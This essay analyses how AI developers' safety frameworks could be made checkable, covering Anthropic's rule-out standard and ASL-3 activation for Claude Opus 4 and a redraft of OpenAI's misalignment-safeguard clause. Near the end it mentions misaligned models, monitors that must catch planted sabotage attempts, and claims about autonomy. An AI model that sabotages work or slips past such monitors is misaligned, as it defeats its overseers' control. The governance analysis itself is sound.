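In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would follow the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. A company could instead let an outsider settle these questions, such as a retired judge with a fixed term and two weeks to rule on each one. The outsider would decide what terms such as "large-scale" cover, but not how dangerous a model is, so they would need little technical knowledge or confidential material. After a ruling, the company could no longer defend itself with an interpretation the outsider had rejected.

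This would sometimes delay a release. The company could also choose a friendly interpreter or never refer a dispute, so employees and outside groups would need the right to refer one themselves. METR's template for models that can do substantial AI research goes further. Before using such a model internally, the company must produce a safety case, which a governance board and a third-party organisation should approve. An outsider then helps judge the risk itself, which is a stronger check but leaves the company less discretion.

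### Notice of amendments

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum notice period. A stronger clause would require 60 days' notice and apply the old text to any model already in development. A critic could then work out which version applied by comparing two dates. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Under the stronger clause, the model would have had to meet the earlier standard.

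The drawback is that a company may have to follow a rule it knows is mistaken. The clause could exempt changes that make the rule stricter, but people may disagree about which changes do that. It would be simpler to let the company adopt the new text early, provided it also complied with the old text.

A company might also claim that an updated model was a new one. METR cites European guidelines under which a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and under which the developer's later versions from that run count as the same model. An investigator could check the company's records for when that run began.

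### The rule-out standard and Claude Opus 4

A rule-out standard changes who has to prove what. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. To make its case, Anthropic had to:

- identify the most likely and serious ways the model could cause harm
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
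- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out
- forecast how much further training and better techniques would improve the results

A critic of a decision to keep the weaker safeguards would have to prove only that Anthropic's case for safety was inadequate, not that the model was dangerous. METR made a finding of this kind in May 2026, when it faulted Anthropic's argument about automated research but accepted the conclusion. Under a strict rule-out standard, such a finding would be good evidence of a breach. Version 2.2's standard was not fully strict, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was sufficient.

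The standard had its first major test with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year.

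Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. It therefore decided to prepare stricter protections for its next top model before knowing whether they were necessary. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet, including on tasks related to acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but could not rule it out.

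Anthropic therefore applied those protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Filters checked what users typed and what the model wrote and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and searched past conversations for harmful use.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit would slow a thief copying them and give staff more time to notice. Anthropic also published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of its internal argument that its measures against misuse were good enough.

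Anthropic called the activation a precaution and reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But its policy required the protections once it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If it had released Opus 4 without them or an equivalent interim measure, its own admission that it could not rule this out would have been enough to show a breach, even though nobody knew whether the model was dangerous.

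### What critics said about the activation

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy did specify the next capability thresholds, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them. Both were partly right. Version 2.2 of the policy contained those thresholds, but Anthropic had left the details of the ASL-4 protections to a future update. In March 2025, it had also noted in its changelog that it would no longer commit to defining the next level's tests in advance.

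Other critics focused on the late change to the security standard. Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process them. Outsiders did not know how many employees this exclusion covered. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so the exclusion might also have weakened the defence against outside hackers.

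Some critics suspected that Anthropic had been failing the old standard before it changed the text, though they accepted that temporary measures could have kept it in compliance. They could not check because they did not know when Anthropic had concluded that the stricter standard applied. A dated determination would have narrowed the dispute considerably.

The standard also could not ensure that the protections worked. Anthropic later disclosed that the filters had been off on its contractors' platforms since the month of the activation.

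### What if a company can rule nothing out?

In May 2025, the standard still gave different results for different models. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, under the older protections because its improvements were more modest. Critics doubted that the evidence was good enough to clear Sonnet 4 either, since AI models were already beating expert virologists on some tests. Anthropic had warned in a footnote of a possibly "substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

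If every new model fails the test, the standard becomes a flat rule that every new model gets the safeguards. Outsiders can check a flat rule more easily because it does not depend on a determination. The rule is also tolerable if the safeguards are not very burdensome. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderate computing overhead, and it has since promised to keep them.

Complying is much harder if the next step is a long pause or security against state-backed hackers. A company that can't rule anything out then has a strong reason to change the rule. Anthropic changed its rule in February 2026, while it was struggling to rule out having reached its lower threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the remaining threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, which puts the burden of proof back on critics. Anthropic has since declared that it met this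 threshold, but a less candid company could have said nothing without breaking the same promise.

A framework could reduce this pressure by requiring lighter safeguards when the finding is "we cannot rule it out" and more demanding ones when the evidence is stronger, much as OpenAI added security requirements for Astra before designating it as Critical.

### A redraft of OpenAI's clause

For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and its own experts judged that the model lacked such autonomy.

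The redraft below is an illustration. OpenAI has not proposed it, and the numbers are placeholders. The redraft would supplement OpenAI's general promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

| Illustrative wording | What the change does | What OpenAI still judges |
|---|---|---|
| "This clause applies to every model that we rate, or treat, as High or Critical in cybersecurity." | Autonomy is no longer a hidden condition, and OpenAI's own rating is the trigger | The rating |
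| "We will comply before more than 50 employees can use the model, and before it runs with internet access, including in tests." | Access logs can show when the duty began, and tests like the one in July are covered | Who gets access, and when |
| "By then, the Safety Advisory Group will record which claims in Appendix C.2 it relies on. Each safeguard must reach the level of effectiveness that we set before testing it." | OpenAI already sets such levels, but missing one would now be a breach | Which claims to rely on, and what levels to set |
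| "If we rely on a lack of autonomy, we will record before testing what result would count against us." | OpenAI keeps its exemption but must support it with evidence | Which tests to use |
| "The chief executive will sign the decision and attach any dissent. We will send the record to the outside interpreter the same day and publish a summary within 30 days." | The decision has a date, and OpenAI need not announce an unreleased model immediately | Whether to overrule the group |
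| "The interpreter will settle any dispute about this wording within 14 days." | OpenAI no longer has the last word on what the clause means | How dangerous the model is |
| "We may weaken this clause only for models whose pre-training starts at least 60 days after we publish the change." | OpenAI cannot relax the rule for a model already in training | What to require of later models |

Appendix C.2 lists five claims that OpenAI can use to argue that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including reliable oversight and a lack of autonomy. Under the redraft, OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex from the same evidence. But it had conceded that its monitoring was not good enough, so it would probably have needed to rely on the claim about autonomy. It would have had to record that claim before giving the model to more than 50 employees. Without that record,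 it would have broken the clause even if the model could barely act alone.

OpenAI would also have had to decide beforehand what score on TerminalBench, or a better test, would prevent it from relying on the claim. If the model had stayed below that score, critics could still have called the test a poor measure of autonomy, but OpenAI would have complied with this part of the clause.

OpenAI could still set itself an easy target, for example by requiring its monitors to catch only 60% of planted sabotage attempts. The redraft allows this, but a reviewer would see the figure and could ask whether any reasonable assessor would accept it as "sufficiently" minimising the risk. The clause would also slow some experiments and require OpenAI to keep more records, so the company might reasonably want a higher limit than 50 employees.

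### Would companies just promise less?

If outsiders can catch a company breaking its promises, the company has a reason to make only easy ones. It might promise to publish a report by a certain date without committing to what the report must show. Any reader can check ten of the promises in Anthropic's current framework (version 3.4), and all ten are procedural, which gives this worry some support.

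Staff may also focus on whatever a reviewer counts. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's security staff may have done this under the company's old policy. A company could complete every record in the redraft using only weak arguments.

The objection is strongest when a checkable step replaces a promise about safety, and weaker when the step is added to that promise and missing it has consequences for the model. For example, OpenAI could be required to apply the full safeguards whenever it failed to file a record on time. Anthropic's rule-out standard worked this way, and it led to nontrivial filters and security controls.

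Readers can also use *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* to identify promises that are too easy to keep. Such a promise would score well on feasibility and badly on effectiveness.

Better drafting can't make a company adopt a demanding clause. The company could write a vaguer one, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework, or drop the safeguard to avoid fines or embarrassment. Only outside pressure, such as a law that sets a minimum level of detail, could penalize that choice. But a company that already intends to apply the safeguards gives up little by accepting a clause like the redraft, and much less than one that wants the option to skip them. Refusing any such clause would therefore be some evidence about a company's intentions, although the company might also have honest concerns about cost or secrecy.
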